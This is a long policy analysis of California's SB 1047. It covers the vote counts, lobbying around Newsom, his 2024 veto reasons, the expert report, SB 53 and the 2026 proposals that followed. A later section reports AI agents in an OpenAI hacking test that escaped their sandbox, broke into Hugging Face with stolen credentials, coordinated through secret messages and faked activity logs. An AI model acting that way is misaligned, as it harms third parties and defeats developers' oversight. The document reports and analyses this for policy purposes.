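A few opponents did respond to the new text. The eight groups that jointly asked for a veto complained that CalCompute had shrunk to a feasibility study, a result of the amendments. In their letter opposing the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the improvements before explaining why "substantial problems" remained.

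### What the votes show

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and approved the amended version 30 to 9 in August. No votes rose by eight but yes votes fell by only two, so the bill lost less support than the rise in no votes suggests. According to LegiScan, seven of the 40 senators did not vote in May, while the August totals leave only one seat without a vote. A bill needs 21 ayes to pass the Senate however many members abstain, so not voting has the same practical effect as voting no.

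Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the August result as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, so one senator probably added a yes vote after the first count. By either count, the bill had far more votes than it needed.

Party loyalty may explain much of the rise in open opposition. Republicans held nine Senate seats by late August, and those on the Assembly privacy committee went from withholding their votes to voting no. The campaign gave Republicans reasons to oppose the bill publicly, but they may have disliked it already.

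Opposition did not entirely follow party lines. Devon Mathis, a Republican who voted for the bill in the Assembly, said it was time for "Big Tech" to play by "some kind of a rule", according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The article also said the bill had "squeaked by" in the Assembly, which fits the early count of 41 ayes but not the final 48.

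It is impossible to tell from the votes how many legislators the campaign persuaded, because the bill changed between May and August. Some senators who voted yes in August might have rejected the July text, in which case the amendments saved votes that the campaign had put at risk. Even so, the bill lost only two ayes in the Senate after months of lobbying, and the opponents achieved much more by changing the text. They also kept the bill's support in the Assembly below the 54 votes, a two-thirds majority, needed to override a veto.

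## The governor's veto and his stated reasons

After the legislature passed SB 1047, only Newsom could stop it. White and Korte (2024) wrote in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that the bill's critics had put more of their hopes in him with each vote. Adam Kovacevich, who ran the Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that he expected a veto because the governor "really has an eye on the overall state economy". Both sides lobbied Newsom's office heavily in September, and he vetoed the bill on September 29, a day before the deadline.

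### The opponents' access to Newsom

On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". Neither phrase accurately described the final bill, which required reasonable care and penalized developers only for breaking its rules. The coalition also objected to the identity checks on cloud customers and the shutdown requirement, both of which were still in the bill.

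Meta also held events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill, according to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*. The Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* quoted its lyric "veto the chains that hold us down".

Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to the governor, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article that supported the bill. A Capitol Weekly profile said Kinney co-founded the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors in 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) described him as a political adviser to Newsom whose firm also took money from companies to influence the governor and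 his staff. The friendship became notorious in November 2020, when Newsom attended Kinney's birthday party at an expensive restaurant during the pandemic. Emily Rusch of the California Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, said Kinney's work as both adviser and lobbyist could make people ask whether his advice to Newsom served the public or his clients.

No public record shows what Kinney told Newsom about SB 1047. The hire is good evidence that Andreessen Horowitz wanted someone Newsom trusted, but not that Newsom took Kinney's advice.

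Ron Conway, a San Francisco startup investor, had supported both Newsom and Wiener, according to White and Korte. The Los Angeles Times reported that he was among several technology executives and investors who each gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign to defeat a recall. Transformer wrote that Conway had reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill and that he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French startup Mistral. Anthropic's chief executive, however, had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In a 2025 profile, Capitol Weekly called Conway "someone Gavin Newsom listens to on all things tech", but said he did not usually go to the Capitol himself.

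White and Korte reported that some of the other lobbying firms opponents hired also had principals with ties to Newsom, but did not name them. But in the same month, Newsom signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from the industry groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

Wiener seems to have had less contact with the governor's office. He told KQED's *California Blinks* that Newsom's office had not engaged with his while the bill was moving through the legislature. If so, he spent the summer amending the bill without knowing what Newsom would accept. By contrast, when Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same weekend, he wrote that he had offered several amendments to it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

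### The appeals to sign

On September 9, the day the bill reached Newsom, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for those risks, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories were a small fraction of those companies' staff, but they contradicted what several of their employers were telling Newsom, and their work had left them well placed to judge whether the tests were practical.

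Later that month, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures joined in with a letter to Newsom. The signers included Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal and the producer Shonda Rhimes. They asked him to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", the Los Angeles Times reported. In a press release quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the bill's sponsors later put the number of artists at more than 180. Few of them had any expertise in AI safety, but many had recently fought studios over AI copies of performers, and Newsom could expect newspapers to cover what they said.

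The sponsors' list also included the state's labor federation and unions representing service workers, grocery workers, ironworkers and actors. Unions are important allies for a Democratic governor. Their main worry about AI was jobs, which the bill did not address, so they may have cared less about its details than the researchers did. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a family advocacy group, appealed to Newsom as a father and compared AI with social media, where parents had been "always playing catch up".

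Elon Musk's endorsement was the most surprising. He said it was a "tough call" but that, "all things considered", California should pass an AI safety law (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). He was not acting out of friendship with Wiener, whom he had once called an "utter scumbag". His support may not have helped much with Newsom, though, because the two had fallen out. Newsom said that a deepfake of Kamala Harris that Musk had shared on X prompted him to sign new limits on deceptive election videos.

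### Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce

Newsom first publicly explained his thinking about the bill on September 17 at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and godfather to Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him. During the conversation, Newsom signed several bills against election deepfakes, which he admitted was a bit of a "stunt". Earlier that day, he had announced in a video with Fran Drescher, president of the actors' union, two laws protecting performers from unauthorized digital copies.

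Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with the laws he was signing, which he called "surgical". He said the bill could have an "outsized impact", and he worried about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (TechCrunch, *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047*, 2024). "I can't solve for everything," he said. "What can we solve for?" He wanted to separate AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones.

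Opponents had used the same language. The *Open Letter* page, which its organizers had apparently updated the day before, warned Newsom that the bill would stifle open-source development and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment. He did not necessarily take the phrase from them, because lawyers and politicians often use it. The concern about open source was more specific and was one of the campaign's main arguments.

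TechCrunch understood Newsom to suggest that people had exaggerated how quickly signing SB 1047 would disrupt the industry. He was more concerned about what several "wrong bills" could do to California's competitiveness over a few years, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. His audience worked in technology, so he may have stressed the points they wanted to hear. He also spoke of "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme dangers.

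About three dozen AI bills were on Newsom's desk, but he said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". He added that he wasn't sure many people had read it, though many had feelings about it. Backstage, he had watched two leading figures in AI argue over whether he should sign. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He was probably joking about how divided his advisers and visitors were, but the joke was awkward because his friends were working for one side.

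### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted the bill's purpose. He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

#### The size threshold

Newsom argued that a law should regulate AI systems based on their actual risks, regardless of what they cost to train. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

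The CalChamber coalition had made this argument since March, and Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the compute threshold all summer. In August, the eight groups that jointly asked for a veto called the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*.

Newsom's objection also described the bill's text accurately. A model trained to design proteins could help someone make a toxin yet cost far less than the bill's $100 million threshold. Newsom did not mention that a state agency could have updated the compute thresholds, which partly met his demand for rules that "keep pace with the technology". The agency could not have lowered the cost threshold, however.

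The threshold was meant to spare startups and universities. If Newsom wanted to cover smaller models, he was asking for a law that would reach many more companies, and the campaign had spent months warning that SB 1047 already reached too many. Transformer called this reasoning "nonsensical", because a more expansive bill would have had even less chance of passing. That political prediction is fair, but it does not show that Newsom was wrong about small models. He could have signed the bill and asked the legislature to deal with dangerous small models later.

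#### The "false sense of security"

Newsom wrote that by covering only the largest models, the bill could give people a "false sense of security" about how well the state had AI under control. This went further than the usual complaint that the bill would miss some dangers. The campaign had made similar arguments, but about what companies would do rather than what the public would believe. Meta's Rob Sherman had said the bill would make AI less safe, and NVCA told Newsom in September that the bill would stop businesses from developing technology to protect people against dangerous models built elsewhere.

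Newsom gave no evidence for his worry that the bill might make people relax too much. That can happen after a law passes, and a law with a reassuring name and weak rules might be worse than none if it makes legislators feel they have finished the job. Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, told KQED that the amendments had "watered down" SB 1047 and that its value was mostly symbolic. His comments could be taken to support Newsom's worry, but Marcus thought the veto sent the worse signal, that nobody would make Silicon Valley clean up its own mess.

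The bill's duties covered only a defined list of catastrophes and a handful of very expensive models. Senator Scott Wiener responded that the veto left the public with even less protection. He said companies' promises to make their models safe "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", Roll Call reported. Nathan Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement released by Wiener's office.

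#### Where a company deploys a model

Newsom also wrote that the bill ignored whether an AI system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

This was close to what Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz had argued, that governments should regulate applications of AI. But Newsom did not conclude, as they did, that developers should be free of rules, and his worry about small, specialized models suggests that he was willing to regulate some models based on their capabilities. Still, of the reasons he gave, this one drew most on ideas the bill's opponents had promoted.

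The criticism is correct that the safety duties depended on a model's size and not on its use, but the part about "basic functions" is misleading because the bill set no standards for them. A company that used someone else's covered model to summarize emails would have had no safety duties, and the model's developer would have had to guard against critical harms, not bad summaries.

Newsom's criteria would suit a law about biased hiring software or medical advice better than they suit the dangers in SB 1047. Someone could use a chatbot to plan a biological attack at home, on an ordinary subscription, without any company having deployed the model in a high-risk environment. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the alternative to safety rules for developers was to let companies build unsafe systems and then restrict what people may do with them, "with no way to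 enforce that on users". The claim about enforcement is too strong in general, because police do catch some people who misuse technology, but it is more persuasive for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see what users are doing.

Newsom's objections about size and deployment also led the press to describe the veto in different ways. Brice reported that Newsom had found the bill too broad, while the Los Angeles Times emphasized that it targeted only the largest systems. Both were right, because Newsom thought the bill covered too few models and regulated too many uses of the models it did cover.

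#### Empirical evidence

Newsom's last objection was that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant measuring what models can do now and using the trend to predict what they will be able to do next. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of a better approach.

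Many opponents had said something similar. The University of California researchers had called AI risk forecasting unscientific, Representative Zoe Lofgren had written that the science was in its infancy, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had called the bill's requirements "premature". After the veto, Ng quoted Newsom's phrase with approval in *A victory for innovation and open source* and thanked Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun and others for helping to defeat the bill.

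The bill's numbers did not come from experiments. Wiener had taken the figure of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that point. The bill's duties were less arbitrary. Developers would have had to test their models, consider the Institute's guidance, pay for outside audits and report safety incidents. Newsom vetoed the bill for lack of evidence, but these duties would have given the state evidence it did not have.

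Newsom had written that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he did not say how much evidence would be enough to justify penalties. No such catastrophe has happened, so the only evidence available comes from tests and forecasts. A defender of the veto could still argue that the state should gather that evidence before threatening penalties. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the final bill was imperfect but "a promising first step", according to KQED.

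### Which of the campaign's arguments Newsom used

Newsom used only some of the opponents' arguments, and he openly rejected one. OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several members of Congress had told him to leave AI safety regulation to the federal government, especially where national security was involved. He replied that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", particularly if Congress did not act.

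| Argument against the bill | In the veto message? |
|---|---|
| It would miss dangerous small models | Yes |
| It should regulate uses of AI | Partly |
| The evidence is not good enough | Yes |
| It would hold back innovation | Yes, in general terms |
| Washington should act instead | Rejected |
| Developers could go to jail | No |
| It would end open-source AI | No |
| Developers would be liable for other people's misuse | No |
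| Startups could not afford to comply | No |
| Companies would leave California | No |
| Developers could not provide a "kill switch" | No |
| China would overtake the United States | No |

Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he feared "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He did not say that companies would leave the state, though a reader who knew the campaign might infer that threat from his words.

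Newsom's stated reasons did not include the jail claim because the bill that reached him created no crime. Wiener had removed the perjury clause in August.

His silence on open source is harder to explain, because he had singled it out at Dreamforce only 12 days earlier. Legislators had narrowed the shutdown duty in June and clarified it in August, before he spoke there, so those amendments cannot explain the change. He has not explained it publicly. Perhaps his staff found the claim hard to support once they read the final text closely, or perhaps he thought his general remarks about innovation covered it. Ng still counted the veto as a victory for open source, as the title of his article shows.

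Newsom did not criticize the shutdown requirement either. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, he asked state agencies how California could require a kill switch.

### What Newsom offered instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state write "workable guardrails" for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They were to produce the kind of analysis he thought SB 1047 lacked. He also promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session. The group published its final report in June 2025.

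He also pointed to the AI bills he had signed. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) gave the total as 17 in 30 days, although it listed 18. The bills included limits on sexual and political deepfakes, rules for health insurers that use AI to review treatment, and a requirement for developers to publish information about their training data. Several had faced opposition of their own, but none required a company to test whether its model could help cause a catastrophe.

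The closest was SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, which Newsom signed the same day. It required the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with AI developers to examine the risks to energy companies, and Newsom told it to examine water suppliers next, then communications. The law did not require developers to change how they trained or released their models.

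Opponents of the bill supported the veto. Google praised Newsom for keeping California at the forefront of "responsible AI tools", and OpenAI also welcomed the decision, according to Campus Technology's *California Governor Vetoes AI Regulation Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach* (2024). Nancy Pelosi thanked him less than an hour after the veto. Conway offered to work with him on "a responsible and safe AI regulatory framework", White and Korte reported.

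The bill's supporters objected most to the choice of Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047 and had her own startup. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents of one set of safeguards in charge of designing the next, and doubted that anything meaningful would come of it. Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out "the experts who are building in AI". If founders and academics had a conflict of interest, she said, so did the big technology companies, which had always had the most say. Li had a point about expertise, but Olle was objecting to who would lead the work, not who could take part.

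## How much the campaign had to do with the veto

SB 1047's opponents got the veto they wanted, but that does not show that they changed Newsom's mind. He vetoed roughly one in six bills that reached him in 2024, and venture capital firms had campaigned against few of the vetoed bills. At least four explanations for this veto are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
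|---|---|
| Industry pressure | Newsom hears from the opponents' lobbyists before deciding, uses arguments that mainly companies made, and vetoes other bills that companies fight |
| Pressure from senior Democrats | He turns against the bill after their August letters and agrees with them that Congress should act instead |
| His own policy judgment | His doubts are older than the campaign, he applies the same tests to other bills, and he changes his mind when the evidence changes |
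| Political ambition | He sides with the voters or donors he needs most, and moves when the public mood does |

More than one of the four explanations could be true. Ron Conway, the investor who reportedly lobbied for the veto, owned stakes in AI companies and was a major Democratic donor close to both Pelosi and Newsom, according to Transformer. If Conway did influence the decision, that would fit three of the four.

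### The evidence from 2024

The timing is consistent with all four. Newsom vetoed the bill six weeks after Pelosi and the eight House Democrats publicly opposed it, and after a month of heavy lobbying. But the legislature did not present it to him until September 9, so he had to decide that month whatever his reasons were. His earlier remarks are more informative. In May 2024, before the investors' public campaign began, he told an AI conference in San Francisco that overregulating AI could put California in a perilous position. He therefore probably had doubts before most of the campaign took place, though the CalChamber coalition had sent his office a copy of its letter in March.

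The opponents had better access to Newsom than Wiener did. Andreessen Horowitz hired one of the governor's friends as a lobbyist, while Wiener said Newsom's office never engaged with his during the session. Transformer concluded that Newsom, with his presidential ambitions, had found it too risky to alienate powerful people in technology. That is possible, but it is an inference from personal connections. Nobody has published an account of a meeting or call that changed his mind, and he heard from the bill's supporters too.

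Pressure from Congress does not explain Newsom's veto message well, because he rejected the members' main argument, that Washington should regulate AI instead. It better explains why he chose Fei-Fei Li on the day of the veto to help design an alternative, since Pelosi had recommended her as a guide to "a better path". But Li was among the best-known AI researchers in the state, so he could easily have thought of her without Pelosi.

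Newsom shared several arguments with the industry, especially that small models can be dangerous. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, since anyone who read the bill could see that it covered only very expensive models. He also left out the claims the campaign had pushed hardest, about jail, open source and companies leaving the state.

The people involved have not settled how much the campaign had to do with the veto. Newsom joked that his decision on a bill like this depended on who had called last. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the House Democrats' letter and then wrote that "Newsom listened", but it did not show that he would have signed the bill without the letter.

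Newsom's record on other technology bills is mixed. In 2024 he signed limits on addictive feeds for children that industry groups opposed. In 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, a bill to make companion chatbots safer for children, after TechNet and other groups ran social media ads against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). Wong (2025) reported in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* that technology companies had threatened to leave California if its politicians did not back down on AI, and that activists thought the threat had worked.

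Newsom said he vetoed AB 1064 because it was so broad that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban", and the R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* endorsed that judgment. He had also contrasted SB 1047 with the "surgical" bills he preferred. But companies fight broad bills hardest, so a governor who sincerely disliked broad rules would veto many of the same bills as one who gave in to lobbyists.

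The effect of Newsom's presidential ambitions is even harder to test, because they could have led him to sign the bill or to veto it. Most voters supported SB 1047 when pollsters described it fairly, but some of the donors he might need opposed it. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee for president that September, and if she had won, Newsom might have had to wait until 2032 to run.

Isolating the campaign's effect would require knowing what Newsom would have done without it, and no similar bill reached him without a fight. The campaign also changed the bill through the August amendments, which removed the perjury clause and most fines in cases without harm. Those changes should have made the bill easier to sign, while the lobbying made it harder. The industry's influence also can't be separated from that of the senior Democrats, who made some of the same arguments and whom lobbyists then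 quoted to the governor.

The campaign probably made the veto easier. Newsom could reject a Democratic senator's bill knowing that Pelosi and eight House Democrats had asked him to, and that prominent academics would defend him. It is unknown whether he would have signed the bill without the campaign.

### The expert group's report

Newsom's later actions are a better test of whether he meant the reasons he gave. If he did, he should have wanted a law that covered small but dangerous models, took account of how people use AI, and was based on evidence.

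Li and two other academics led the group he convened to supply that evidence. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations, and described "substantial risks that could have far-reaching consequences" alongside AI's benefits. The group's main recommendations, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set them out, were these:

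- Developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they are doing about them.
- Developers should have to report safety incidents, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.
- Outsiders should evaluate companies' safety practices.
- Legislators should consider protecting whistleblowers who report serious risks even if the company has broken no law.

The group compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", the dangers beyond those society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. It also thought that no single threshold could identify every dangerous model. It warned against choosing which developers to regulate by company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models.

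Teri Olle's doubt that the group would achieve anything meaningful proved too pessimistic. Its report supported incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, all of which had been in SB 1047, and did not dismiss catastrophic risk as science fiction. But it put much more weight on finding out what companies were doing than on telling them what to do.

### SB 53

Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a way to "boost innovation and protect public safety". The table compares SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047.

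| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Catastrophes | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one, and take reasonable care | Publish and follow one, with no set standard for its contents |
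| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
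| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Planning only | Planning only |

SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use only inside the company.

The bill had been stricter that summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had also talked with TechNet, and Anthropic gave technical help. His staff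 would not say who had asked for which change.

These amendments are clearer evidence of industry influence than anything known about the veto. Legislators dropped the audits while trying to satisfy opponents, even though Newsom's own experts had emphasized outside evaluation.

SB 53 did little to answer two of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. It kept the same compute threshold and put its main duties on an even smaller group of companies. It also ignored whether a company used a model for something risky or trivial. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet pointed out the first problem before Newsom signed SB 53. They quoted the expert group's warning about small developers and argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". That was a fair reading of the group's report, though an awkward argument for a business coalition that had spent a year warning about the burden on startups.

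Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, so the size threshold had probably mattered less to him than how much the law demanded. His objection about evidence is easier to reconcile with that decision, because published safety plans and incident reports would give the state more information about AI without requiring it to decide which precautions were adequate. A less generous explanation is that he signed SB 53 because it left out what the largest companies had disliked most.

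#### How the opponents of 2024 responded

Opposition to SB 53 was much smaller. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that had registered against SB 1047. The committee's September 2025 list for SB 53 had nine opponents, and four of them would have dropped their opposition if the bill were changed. Some groups may not have updated their positions by then.

OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased", Tech Policy Press reported. Even Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said it had "some thoughtful provisions". Google took no public position, and Anthropic supported the bill.

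Two trade associations, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, asked for a veto even though some of their member companies had softened their opposition. CalChamber and its allies complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Newsom signed the law over the objections of several groups that had fought SB 1047. This is evidence that he didn't simply do what the industry's lobbyists wanted, but it is weak evidence because the most important companies had largely stopped fighting by then.

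### When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face

SB 53 did not require a report on the first major incident of the kind Wiener had worried about. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and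 broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions before Hugging Face stopped it.

The research nonprofit METR later found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local reported that some had also faked parts of their activity logs.

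At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless it does so during a test designed to provoke deception.

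Snow's answer is open to some doubt, because faking logs is deceptive and OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. But he gave it before METR published its findings. The 2025 amendments had also limited several categories to incidents that caused actual harm, so OpenAI might have had to report this incident under an earlier draft.

#### Wiener's case for the original bill

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, when he was running for Congress, he was defending SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, and told Mission Local that it would have applied to the attack. He recalled that people had dismissed the risks as science fiction and said, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong."

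He was probably right about reporting. SB 1047's reporting rule covered incidents in which a model's controls failed or a model acted without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Agents escaping a sandbox and attacking another company would fit that description well, even if nobody were hurt.

It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The final text let developers test a model before completing the required safety assessment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards to get a realistic result. The bill would still have required cybersecurity protections appropriate to the risks, but a developer can meet a reasonable-care standard and still miss an unknown software flaw.

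The strongest argument for SB 1047 concerns audits. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits of whether a developer was complying with the law, and the developer could not have excluded that question. Nathan Calvin, whose organization had co-sponsored the bill, said the state could have started work on mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years".

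Two of the Democrats who had asked for the veto, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the same site that they had no regrets. Khanna still wanted federal regulation, but Congress had not passed any comprehensive AI law. Both lawmakers had called the bill's concerns hypothetical in 2024. The escape of AI systems from human control was no longer hypothetical, but the mass casualties that SB 1047 was mainly about had not yet occurred.

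### Newsom's orders and recommendations

Newsom's office at first defended the existing law, SB 53. On September 9, Mission Local quoted his spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, as saying the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require outside evaluations, independent checks of companies' safety plans and a kill switch, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a story first published by CalMatters. He also asked how to widen incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". SB 1047 had contained versions of all four measures. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the order itself did not require a kill switch.

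The recommendations came out on November 18 and in some ways went beyond the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent experts should test models throughout training, development and deployment.
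- In an emergency, the state should be able to order a company to shut down a model immediately.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

Under SB 1047, developers would have written their own safety protocols, only a court could have ordered a shutdown, and nobody could have capped AI self-improvement. Newsom's office named four expert advisers for the new report, none of whom had led the 2024 group: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

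On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI safety laws before the legislature passed them. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), also a CalMatters story. He did not name the lawmakers, but Senator Jerry McNerney had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development.

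The next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably make the decision. In September, neither he nor the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's plan, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

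### What the reversal implies

Newsom could say he had followed the evidence. In 2024 he wrote that regulation should be based on what AI systems could demonstrably do, and in 2026 they were shown to have escaped from their developers. He did not criticize the kill switch or the audits in his veto message. The proposal for standards covering all AI companies also fits his earlier complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, a problem SB 53 had not resolved.

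The politics had changed as well. Miller (2026) reported that November, in *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?*, that Newsom was preparing to run for president in 2028. In April, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) had described him as positioning himself as "the inverse of President Trump on AI". A month later, in *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI*, the columnist Erika Smith (2026) wrote that he was walking "a very fine political line" as AI began to upset Americans' lives and jobs. He was also about to leave office, so he could propose strict rules without having to enforce them.

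His timing slightly favors the political explanation. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, but Newsom did not order new recommendations until mid-September. By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had endorsed a slowdown. But companies had also disclosed more incidents, so the evidence had grown as well.

The industry's position had also changed. Anthropic and OpenAI now said they would accept outside monitoring, and OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom supported mandatory oversight only after the leading companies had become more willing to accept it, which is also what we would expect if he had yielded to them in 2024.

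The R Street Institute, which had asked for the 2024 veto, thought Newsom had been right then but had since abandoned his reasons. It was writing about an earlier order on state purchasing, which he signed in spring 2026. The order directed agencies to develop certifications in which AI vendors would explain their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and civil rights. R Street objected that the order left these terms undefined and would treat a tool for summarizing meetings like one for predicting crime. "Essentially, Newsom implemented the exact framework he decried in 2024," it wrote.

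That comparison is strained, since a state has more reason to be selective about what it buys than about what companies may sell. R Street's argument would apply more directly to the November recommendations, because standards for all AI companies could burden harmless products. But those recommendations were a response to dozens of actual incidents, so Newsom could at least claim to have met his own demand for evidence.

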